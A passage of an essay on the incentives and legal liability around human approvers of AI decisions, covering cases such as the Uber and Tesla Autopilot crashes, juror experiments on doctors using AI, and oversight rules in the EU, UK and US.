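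De Chiara and colleagues assume that whoever is liable can pay. Chen and Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, study products such as self-driving cars, whose failures might do so much harm that full liability is impractical. Firms then give the AI too much autonomy. Chen and Hua find that making firms pay more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can reduce this autonomy and benefit society, even if it discourages research. In the simple model, this means setting *s* above 1 for ordinary errors because it is far below 1 for catastrophes. In the version published in *The Economic Journal*, they add that when research targets the extreme risk itself, regulating that risk can work better than liability.

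### The approver's own incentives

Even a firm that wants real review may not get it, because the approver has her own interests. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. She usually has less at stake than her employer but does all the work of checking. She may therefore skip a check her employer would want, even if she understands the AI perfectly. A small difference in her ability to spot errors can determine whether she checks.

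Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with a clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician matched the expert labels in 44.7% of cases when working alone and 39.5% when assisted by an AI, which scored 36.8% on its own. The assisted readings took about a third less time. Fitted to these figures, the model implies that the clinician detected about 9% of the AI's errors. The clinician matched the labels in just two fewer cases with the AI than alone, so this is only an example of how to apply the model.

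The simple model can also include the approver's incentives. Suppose each minute of review costs her $0.10, perhaps because her bonus depends on volume. Her expected blame for approving an error is the penalty multiplied by the chance that someone traces the error to her. She also expects some trouble over the delay each time she rejects something. With a 1% error rate, she reviews at all only if the blame exceeds the trouble by more than $50. For her to spend 5.5 minutes, the difference must be $200. If the trouble exceeds the blame, she is better off not finding the error.

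If a quota leaves the approver 18 seconds per decision, she catches about 6% of errors, however much she cares. Such a quota is a mistake if the firm pays for all the harm, but a manager judged on volume may set it anyway.

Approvers are blamed for delay when they reject something. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says an overseer has real authority only if "overriding carries no career cost under a throughput metric". When an approver delays a payment, everybody notices the same day, but if she lets a bad payment through, the problem may not surface for months, and someone would still have to connect it with her.

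Blame for errors, by contrast, gives approvers a reason to stay alert, but even a severe penalty may not be enough. In 2018, a self-driving Uber hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was streaming a television show. JOLT Digest reports that Uber settled with the victim's family and prosecutors charged the driver. It links her distraction to the way attention fades when people passively monitor a system that rarely fails. A penalty does little to prevent such lapses if staying alert becomes harder every hour and an accident seems very unlikely.

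An approver can also be blamed for disagreeing with the AI. Dai and Singh (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence on Call*, compare two liability rules for physicians who use AI to choose between a standard and a nonstandard treatment. Under the rule they describe as prevailing, a physician who gives the standard treatment is never liable, whatever the AI recommended. Under a proposed alternative, she is liable for harm only if she departed from the AI's recommendation. Agreeing with the AI would then always protect her, even when she had good reason to think it was wrong. Dai and Singh find that neither rule is better for all patients. Under both rules, physicians who are already sure of the treatment may use the AI to collect the fee and ignore its advice.

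An employer can pay workers directly for checking. Huang and colleagues find that rewards for verification lead more workers to check, as long as the employer can observe the checking. A firm can easily log how long a file was open, but has a much harder time telling whether anyone read it.

### What the model leaves out

In the simple model, every error costs the same, but actual errors vary. The firm that pays for a tenth of the harm would want some real review wherever an error could do more than $5,000 of damage, and the full 5.5 minutes of review at $20,000. The same approver may therefore give large decisions a real review and small ones only a nominal one, a difference that wouldn't show up in an average catch rate.

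The model also leaves out false alarms. If a careful reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of correct outputs, and each mistake costs $50, the firm loses about $2.50 per decision. That is a large part of the roughly $6.45 it gains from the best review at *s* = 1 without false alarms. The model also assumes that the catch rate stays the same as errors become rarer. Experiments suggest that it may fall, which would make review of a very reliable AI worth even less.

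The model counts each caught error as one correction, but an approver who notices a fault in the software may prevent the same error in thousands of later cases. A firm that has just introduced an AI system may therefore sensibly pay for more review than the formula implies.

Finally, the model holds *B* constant, as if customers, courts and insurers valued every approver equally. They may have to, because careful and careless approvers produce the same signature. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that a provider can prove its oversight is real only by promising to pay if the work fails, since that promise costs more for a provider who doesn't check. If the client can prove only half of the failures, the provider has to promise at least twice the loss to make up for the rest. It also needs the money to pay and a court willing to enforce the promise. Bauer, who runs a compliance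 consultancy, knows of no court that has yet accepted maintaining human oversight as a reason to enforce payment of more than the actual loss.

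## Who pays when an approved action does harm

In the model above, a firm gains a great deal if an approver's presence lowers the share of the harm it pays for. An approver employed by the firm usually doesn't lower that share. Under *vicarious liability*, an employer must compensate people whom its employees negligently injure in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Suppose a pharmacy chain's software proposes ten times the correct dose and a staff pharmacist approves it without looking. The patient can sue the pharmacist, but she will also sue the chain, which has more money. Some legal systems let the chain recover the payment from the pharmacist afterwards, but few employees could afford it.

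Having a pharmacist approve the prescription may make the patient's case easier. If the software had filled it alone, the patient would have to show that the software was defective or that the chain was careless in choosing, testing or monitoring it, which takes expensive expert evidence. With a pharmacist involved, she only has to show that a competent pharmacist would have questioned the dose.

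A salaried approver can still help the firm defend itself. If she reviewed the dose carefully and missed something any competent pharmacist could have missed, she wasn't negligent, so the chain isn't liable for negligence on her part. But this defence depends on how good her review was, or at least on how good it looks in court. The firm can shift liability to another party only if the approver works for someone else or the case is about something other than compensation.

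### Where liability can move

Liability for harm from an approved action can often fall on the deployer's approver instead of the developer. If diagnostic software suggests the wrong diagnosis and a physician accepts it, Crootof and colleagues think the physician is more likely to be liable than the developer, though they consider the law unsettled. They argue that this discourages developers from building software that diagnoses by itself, since there would be no physician to take on the liability. IDx-DR, an eye-screening system that is one of the few such products, carries malpractice insurance for that reason. Courts in the UK and Ireland had so far seemed reluctant to hold developers of healthcare AI liable, according to *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2020).

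Contracts can also shift liability to the user. Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, describes how developers use contracts, warranties and manuals to make the user responsible for supervising the AI, then cite the user's failure to supervise as grounds for limiting their own liability. A developer may also require a business customer to *indemnify* it (reimburse it for claims). Tschider finds that courts rarely strike down limits on liability unless the drafting is too broad. However, a contract between a developer and a hospital doesn't bind the patient, who never signed it.

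A hospital may be able to shift the cost of a harmful error to a physician. Many doctors who work in American hospitals are independent contractors, and a hospital is usually not liable for a contractor's negligence. If an independent radiologist approves an AI system's reading and the patient is harmed as a result, her malpractice insurer may have to pay. The hospital can still be liable in some cases, such as when the patient reasonably believed that the doctor worked for the hospital, as people in an emergency room often do. It also remains liable for its own carelessness, such as buying software it had reason to distrust.

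Developers can also argue that the physician's later negligence broke the causal link between their own conduct and the injury. They would say that the software only made a suggestion and the physician chose to act on it. Courts generally reject this argument when the later negligence was foreseeable, and automation bias is now hard to call unforeseeable. A related American rule may help developers more. Makers of prescription drugs can usually satisfy their duty to warn by warning the physician, who is supposed to pass the information on. A developer of diagnostic software could claim that the same rule covers its product.

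An approver may matter most for punitive damages, which a court can add to compensation in order to punish a defendant. In many US states, a company owes punitive damages for an employee's conduct only if management took part in it, approved it or was itself reckless. If one careless approver ignored the rules, the company can present the case as an individual's lapse, but that is harder to do if management set a quota of 18 seconds per review.

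### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on the approver without changing who pays. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. An operator with little control over the system takes the moral and legal blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish argues that this can happen unintentionally, through how engineers design systems and how journalists report on failures.

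Her main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Maintenance workers accidentally cut off the flow of water to the plant's steam generators. A relief valve opened as designed but then jammed, and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident far worse. But they had no direct reading of a critical water level, and the tank they used to infer it stayed full throughout. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging filters behind the original problem and chose not to shut down the reactor. Within two weeks of the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline attributing it primarily to human error.

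The operators made serious mistakes, which Elish doesn't deny, but she argues that the press and even the presidential commission gave those mistakes more weight than the decisions of the people who had designed the control room and run the plant. Her claim is about blame, and it doesn't show that the plant's owner saved money. Finding out whether a human operator shields a company requires looking separately at who faced charges and who paid.

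### The Uber test car

The Uber crash mentioned above happened in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when a test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. The car's sensors detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact, but its software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian or predict her path. Uber had set the Volvo's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Some months before the crash, it had also cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

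In 2019, a county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of probation. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such crashes, named her inattention as the probable cause but also faulted Uber's safety procedures and supervision of its drivers.

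Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, calls Vasquez a "liability sponge" who took the blame for failures in the automation's design. That may be fair for the criminal case, but Uber still faced a civil claim, which it settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks for an undisclosed sum. Vasquez also fits Elish's definition less well than the Three Mile Island operators do, since she could have braked if she had been watching the road. But Uber had arranged the work in a way that made such lapses likely.

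Prosecutors might not have charged Uber even if the driver's seat had been empty. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. There was no driver in the taxi to blame, but federal prosecutors didn't charge Cruise over the injury. They charged it with filing a false report about the crash, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The woman survived and a human driver had hit her first, so the two cases aren't closely comparable. Still, prosecutors seldom charge companies over accidents, whether or not there is an individual to charge instead.

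### *Benavides v. Tesla*

Tesla relies on its customers to supervise its Autopilot software much as other developers rely on approvers, though the customers don't approve each action in advance. Its manual tells drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to act immediately. This reliance on drivers worked well for Tesla in court until 2025. In April 2023, a jury found for Tesla in the case of a driver whose car had swerved into a curb. Another jury did so that October, after a car left a highway at 65 miles per hour and hit a tree, killing its driver. In 2024, Tschider wrote that such suits were unlikely to succeed.

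*Benavides v. Tesla* arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22 and standing nearby, and severely injured her boyfriend. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, and Tesla argued that this had overridden the software's control of the car's speed.

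In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) reports. The jury valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million. Tesla owed about $43 million of this, because a defendant in Florida generally pays only for its own share of the fault. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

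McGee's presence saved Tesla $86 million, two-thirds of the compensatory damages, but the punitive award against the company was more than twice what he had saved it.

The plaintiffs had evidence that Tesla knew drivers weren't supervising Autopilot. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*, the car sounded a warning when McGee stopped paying attention, and if he ignored it, he got a "strikeout" that disabled Autopilot. He could turn it back on by shifting into park and then back into drive. He had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the day of the crash. An expert for the plaintiffs thought a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. Tesla called this speculative, but Judge Beth Bloom let the jury hear it.

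Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation before the trial, but she let the plaintiffs seek punitive damages. In a passage quoted by Fortune (2025), she wrote that a jury could reasonably find that Tesla had acted "in reckless disregard of human life" to develop its product and maximise profit. WSHB, a law firm that wrote about the verdict from the defence side, attributes much of the punitive award to Tesla's marketing of Autopilot, which the plaintiffs used in their closing argument. If WSHB is right, a company that advertises autonomy but tells users in its manual to supervise constantly is more exposed to punitive damages than one that advertises more modestly.

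Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and several groups filed briefs supporting it that July. The Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that punitive damages have no legal basis when the jury considered the driver primarily responsible. A ruling on that ground would restore much of the protection that firms get from having a human in charge. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation that Tesla owes, Electrek reports. The appeal was still pending in July, according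 to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also filed a brief for Tesla.

The possible outcomes differ greatly in how much of the harm Tesla would pay for, if the jury's $129 million is taken as the measure of it:

| Result of the appeal | Tesla pays | Share of the $129 million |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment stands | $243 million | 188% |
| Punitive damages limited to three times Tesla's compensation | $170 million | 132% |
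| No punitive damages | $43 million | 33% |
| Judgment for Tesla | nothing | 0% |

Tesla's average share over all Autopilot crashes is lower than the first row suggests, since it has settled many suits and won others.

### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

Few lawsuits over AI advice reach a verdict, so researchers give hypothetical cases to people who could serve on a jury. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited a representative sample of 2,000 US adults in March 2020. Each read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI system on the dose of a chemotherapy drug. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or a non-standard dose of 4,500 mg, and the doctor gave either that dose or the other one. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable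 physician could have made the same decision, with a higher rating implying less risk of liability.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with new participants in the United States and Germany. They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts to decide whether a doctor was negligent. The average ratings, after exclusions such as people who failed comprehension or attention checks, were:

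| The doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Accepted advice to give the non-standard dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected the non-standard dose and gave the standard one | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected the standard dose and gave the non-standard one | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

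All four groups thought it more reasonable to accept advice to give the standard dose than to reject it, which is unsurprising because rejecting it meant departing from both the AI's advice and ordinary practice. In the third row, the AI recommended five times the normal dose. Americans in 2020 rated a doctor who rejected this advice as slightly less reasonable than one who followed it. The later samples show no clear difference between the two doctors, so rejecting unusual advice may no longer hurt a doctor legally. But it didn't protect the doctor either, even though she gave the standard treatment.

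Among Americans, the gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice shrank from 1.9 points to 0.7 over three years. People may have become less impressed by AI, but the two surveys also used different recruitment panels and had somewhat different exclusion criteria, which could also explain some of the change.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked for something closer to a verdict. Their experiment, published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, had more than 1,300 participants judge radiologists who had missed an abnormality, either a brain bleed or a problem in the chest. Some participants read a version without AI. Others learned that an AI system had missed the abnormality too, or that it had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. Some also learned how often the AI made mistakes. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives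 these results for the brain bleed:

| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants knew how often its all-clears were wrong | about a third |
| AI found the bleed, but the radiologist disagreed | nearly three-quarters |

The radiologist made the same mistake every time. When she agreed with an AI that was wrong, she fared about as well as she did without any AI, and the six-point difference could be chance in groups of this size. When she overruled an AI that was right, she fared much worse. An approver who knows this has a reason to approve when in doubt. For example, a radiologist who thinks the AI has raised a false alarm has a reason to accept it anyway, and her patient may then undergo unnecessary tests.

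A hospital that employs the radiologist will pay if she loses a lawsuit, so it shares her incentive and might prefer her to agree with the software, even where her independent judgment would save patients. Telling jurors about the AI's errors reduced the radiologist's liability, so a hospital with good records of those errors may be able to protect doctors who disagree with the software.

In a follow-up, the same group found that an extra reading of a scan can help a doctor in court even if it doesn't change the patient's outcome. They told 282 participants about a radiologist who missed a bleed on a brain scan that an AI system had flagged as abnormal. In one version she read the scan only after the AI had flagged it, and in the other she read it both before and after. The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical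 workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75% of participants thought she had failed in her duty of care when she read the scan once, compared with 53% when she read it twice.

Two careful readings should catch more bleeds than one, so it's reasonable to give a doctor credit for looking twice. But the participants knew only that a second reading took place, and real jurors may not know much more. A hospital could record a second reading that lasts five seconds. Unless the patient's lawyer obtains the system's logs, that hospital might get the same credit as one whose radiologists study every scan again.

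None of these experiments measures how an approver affects the blame on a company, because the only defendant is a doctor and no participant divides damages between her, the hospital and the developer. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) comes closer. Its participants read about cars that a human and a machine controlled together. They mostly blamed whichever one made a mistake, but they blamed the machine less when both did. This suggests that a negligent approver might reduce the blame on a developer, as McGee's 67% share did for Tesla. But any damages would come from the company that built the machine, and people may not be as lenient with a company. A direct test would present the same accident with and without an approver and ask jurors how much the company should pay.

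### When an empty review makes things worse

A firm that knows its approvers don't review anything may be worse off in court than one without approvers. Requiring a check shows that the firm recognised a danger, and it then let people skip the check. Wells Fargo's managers, for example, emailed a colleague an order to stop reading affidavits after her test showed how long it took. An email like that is evidence that management made the decision, rather than a careless employee, which is what many states require for punitive damages. The strikeouts served a similar purpose in *Benavides*. Patients suing the health insurers Cigna and UnitedHealth have also attacked reviews they consider empty.

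A firm can also be liable for a sham review under ordinary negligence law. Htin uses the Learned Hand formula, named after an American judge, under which a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution that costs less than the expected harm the precaution would prevent. In the numerical example above, 5.5 minutes of review costs less than half as much as the harm it prevents, so a court that applied the formula would find the firm negligent for allowing six-second approvals. The firm would then have to pay for all the harm that proper review would have prevented.

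Applying the formula is harder if no reviewer could have found the error. Some AI systems respond to patterns in medical images that people can't see. Htin argues that clinicians can't verify these patterns, and a court may conclude that nobody was negligent for failing to do so. Htin would close this gap by treating the arrangement itself as negligent. A deployer would breach its duty by using a human overseer in a system that isn't designed around what people can do. It would also have to train its overseers to respond when the AI fails. Under current law, a firm might face less risk of liability if its employees can't perform the review than if they can but neglect it.

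The argument that sham review adds to liability also depends on somebody discovering the sham. Most cases settle before trial, and the firm holds the evidence. Firms also have a reason not to test their approvers, because a test showing that they catch 5% of planted errors would create a damaging document, while a firm that never tests them can say it trusted its staff. Published research makes that excuse less convincing. Now that Anthropic has published its test of permission prompts, a company that relies on such prompts alone will find it harder to claim it didn't know they might fail.

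### Laws that change the shield

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defence that firms might use when there is no approver. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Plaintiffs still have to prove their case, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that somebody else was at fault.

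Under that last exception, a developer can't blame its software for acting alone, but it can still blame the physician who accepted the software's advice. The statute may therefore make an approver at another firm slightly more valuable to the developer. It does much less for a deployer with its own approvers, because even if the deployer blames one of them, vicarious liability still makes it pay.

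The European Union's new Product Liability Directive exposes developers to much more liability. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and it covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that its maker was careless, and the maker can't reduce what it owes because a third party contributed to the harm. If defective diagnostic software and a negligent doctor injure a patient, she can claim the full amount from the developer, which may then try to recover part of it from the doctor or the hospital. A contract can't take away the patient's right to claim from the developer.

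Proving a defect in an AI system can be difficult, and the directive allows courts to presume a defect, or to presume that it caused the harm. The claimant must show both that technical complexity makes causation excessively difficult to explain and that the defect or the causal link is likely. Htin mentions only the first condition.

Firms in Europe still have some protection from liability. If the injured person was supposed to supervise the product, as a driver is, her own negligence can reduce or eliminate her compensation. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses. An applicant who loses a job offer or a loan because a recruiter or banker approved a bad recommendation can't claim under it, and neither can a business for its own losses. Such claims depend on other law, usually national rules that require someone to have been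 at fault.

The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would also have made claims based on fault easier, by letting courts presume that a defendant's fault had led to an AI system's harmful output. The proposal exempted cases where the AI only gave information or advice and a person then assessed it and acted. The Commission reasoned that a victim could trace the harm to that person's conduct as easily as if there had been no AI. Wilson and colleagues point out that this exemption gave firms an incentive to describe a system as having a human in the loop without explaining what the human did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

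It might not have covered people who approve AI agents' actions anyway. A doctor who reads an AI's recommendation writes the prescription herself. But when an employee approves an agent's request to make a payment, the agent makes the payment, so a victim could have argued that the AI had done more than give advice.

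## Rules that apply only when no human decides

Many legal rules, like the exemption in the withdrawn AI Liability Directive, depend on whether a person or the software makes the decision. Some require a person to make it. In California, for example, a health insurer may refuse to cover a treatment as medically unnecessary only if a licensed clinician decides that it is. Other rules require audits, notices or licensing for automated decisions but exempt decisions made by a human. Crootof and colleagues use the term *regulatory arbitrage* for keeping a human in the loop because it costs less than complying with the rules for automated decisions.

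Both kinds of rule add to the presence benefit, *B*. How much review they produce depends on what the law accepts as human involvement. Suppose a rule costs a firm $40,000 a year to comply with, and the firm pays for a tenth of the harm its errors do. With the numbers from the model above, a six-second click leaves the firm about six cents worse off per decision, before counting the exemption, so clicking is cheaper than complying for any firm that makes fewer than about 660,000 decisions a year. A full 5.5-minute review leaves the firm $4.35 worse off per decision, which is cheaper than complying only below about 9,200 decisions a year. If the law accepts anyone's presence, nearly every firm can avoid the rule by paying a nominal approver. If the law requires real review and somebody enforces this, mostly firms with few decisions will take the exemption, and the rest will comply with the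 rule.

### "Solely" automated decisions in Europe

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as refusing them credit. A firm may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with that person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The firm must usually let them ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. It must also give them information about the logic involved, and official guidance calls for impact assessments of some systems.

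A firm avoids these duties if a human takes part in the decision, but the article doesn't specify how much that person must do. Crootof and colleagues describe a dispute over this. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that "solely" should be read literally, so even nominal human involvement takes a decision outside the article. European data protection authorities disagreed in guidelines they adopted in 2018, which call for oversight that is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines don't bind courts, but the authorities that adopted them can fine a firm that relies on a token approver.

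The guidelines also give the example of someone who routinely applies automatically generated profiles "without any actual influence on the result", in which case the decision still counts as solely automated. This describes a nominal approver well, but it could also cover a careful reviewer of very accurate software, so a regulator would have to look at more than how often the reviewer disagrees.

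The UK has written the stricter reading into law. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions have applied since February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires firms to consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. It also lets the government specify by regulation what counts.

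The same Act reduced what a firm gains by passing the test. British firms may now make most significant decisions by software alone, as long as they inform the people affected and let them respond, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Tight limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A lender that uses no such data has less reason than before to pay for an approver, real or nominal, because it can send notices and run an appeals desk instead. Relaxing the rule for automated decisions may remove some nominal approvers more cheaply than policing them would.

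### Clinical software that a doctor could check

In the United States, software for diagnosing or treating patients can count as a medical device. Its developer then usually needs clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it, which takes considerable time and money. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports a clinician's decisions.

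To qualify, the software must display or analyse medical information and give recommendations to a health professional. It can't analyse medical images, so a tool that reads X-rays remains a device even if a radiologist checks every reading. The developer must also intend the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the recommendation.

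The last condition comes close to defining real review, but it applies to what the developer intends. Crootof and colleagues point out that the designer must intend a human to be involved, but the law doesn't require the process to depend on one. A developer can meet the condition even if every doctor who buys the product accepts its advice unread. When Duke University built Sepsis Watch, which alerts staff to possible sepsis, its team worked closely with regulators to make sure the system would qualify as decision support rather than a diagnostic device.

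The FDA can still refuse the exemption if the software's design makes review unrealistic. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended use, the intended patients and the required inputs, and explain in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), also addresses the time available for review. The agency was already reluctant to exempt software for time-critical decisions, and Covington (2026), another law firm, says it now treats urgency as a reason why a clinician may be unable to review a recommendation independently. The National Law Review reports that the FDA will also consider the level of automation. The FDA hasn't specified which decisions are time-critical, but a warning about sepsis, which can kill within hours, seems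 a strong candidate.

The FDA has relaxed its position in another respect. According to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, the agency now more explicitly accepts software that offers a single recommendation. A doctor who gets only one option can simply agree with it, without having to choose between several. The change may therefore extend the exemption to products whose users are more likely to become nominal approvers.

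### New York City's test of weight

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for a job or promotion. The employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias no more than a year before using it, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days in advance. A violation costs up to $500 the first time and up to $1,500 after that, and each day of unaudited use counts as a separate violation.

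The law applies only if the tool's output serves "to substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this phrase covers only cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a human's judgment.

This test depends on how much the score counts, regardless of how well the recruiter reviews applications. A recruiter who reads every application carefully is still using a covered tool if she gives its score the most weight. If she follows an employer policy that gives the score no more weight than experience, the tool is exempt, even if she skims each application for ten seconds. Outsiders can't easily tell how much weight a score gets. Most employers have never written down how much each criterion counts, and they decide for themselves whether the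 law applies to them. An employer that wants to avoid the audit can say that its recruiters consider many things, and a rejected candidate will have trouble showing otherwise.

### California and Colorado

California's privacy regulator has written the most detailed description of the human whose presence exempts a firm from rules on automated decisions. Its rules on automated decision-making technology apply from 1 January 2027 to businesses that already used it for significant decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education or healthcare. These businesses must notify people beforehand, explain on request how the technology reached a result, and in many cases let people opt out.

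The rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft would also have covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, so many firms would have faced the rules even with a careful approver. The regulator dropped those words in 2025, which made approvers much more valuable.

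Colorado offers no such exemption. The state repealed and replaced its 2024 AI Act before the law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

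The new statute, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies when a tool's output "materially influences" a decision about matters such as employment, credit, insurance or healthcare. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. Tools that only summarise or organise information for a human are exempt. The firm must tell people that it uses the technology and, if the decision goes against them, explain within 30 days what role the technology played. In that case, they can also have wrong data corrected and ask for human review, which the firm must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable".

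This law still covers a firm that adds an approver if she usually follows the ranking. ZwillGen thinks a firm might be exempt if someone reviews every output alongside the inputs and applies independent judgment, since the tool might then not materially influence the outcome. No court has tested this argument, and it seems hard to prove because a reviewer who has seen a score can't easily show that it didn't influence her.

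Colorado also defines the review that people can ask for. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision and consider the available primary evidence. She must also understand the tool's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind its output, and must not "default to the system output". Only the attorney general can enforce these duties.

Review on request may catch more errors per hour than sign-off on every case. People who ask for review probably have a better claim than average, so the reviewer sees more errors, and they can give her information the software didn't have. The experiments on error-catching suggest that seeing more errors and having more information both help. But the review comes after the refusal, and it does nothing for people who don't ask.

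### The exemption in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the bloc's main law on artificial intelligence, lists uses that it treats as high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring and the assessment of students. Developers of high-risk systems must manage their risks, document them, test them and keep them accurate. Under Article 6(3), a developer can exempt a system on the list if it meets one of four conditions:

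- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by school grade;
- it improves the result of work that a human has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence the earlier assessment without proper human review;
- it prepares for an assessment, for example by finding the relevant legal provisions.

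The exemption is never available if the system profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics or predict her behaviour.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) don't allow a developer to use these conditions by adding an approver and calling its software preparatory. In the Commission's view, human involvement can't change what a system is for, so a developer can't make it low-risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". If the software recommends a result in a particular case, its task isn't preparatory. For example, the guidelines classify a tool that ranks job candidates as high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to recruiters' decisions, even though recruiters can override them. In another example, a tool flags applicants as risky and human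 review is "formally part of the process", but in practice the flag strongly affects who advances.

Under the guidelines, a developer also cannot avoid the rules by splitting a recruitment system into modules that each seem harmless alone. The Commission would assess the modules together if their joint output materially influences a decision, and it applies the same principle to AI agents that work in a chain.

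Human work that helps a developer qualify for the exemption usually comes before the AI's. Software that checks an official's own decision on a benefits claim against earlier decisions may be exempt, but software that gives the official an answer to approve is not. Deciding first should also reduce automation bias. If the software flags a discrepancy, "proper" review means re-examining everything that went into the first assessment, not only the flag.

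Developers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. They must document their reasons before selling the system and register it in a public EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, simplified the registration form but kept both duties. Authorities can therefore see which developers have claimed the exemption, whereas New York City has no register of employers that consider themselves outside Local Law 144.

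Critics can fairly object that the Commission's position treats careful and careless deployers alike. A bank whose staff examine every credit decision must use a system that meets the same requirements as a bank whose staff approve decisions without reviewing them. The approach removes firms' incentive to add nominal approvers, but it also removes any incentive in this part of the Act to add real ones, so the Act has to require real oversight directly.

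### Rules that demand a person

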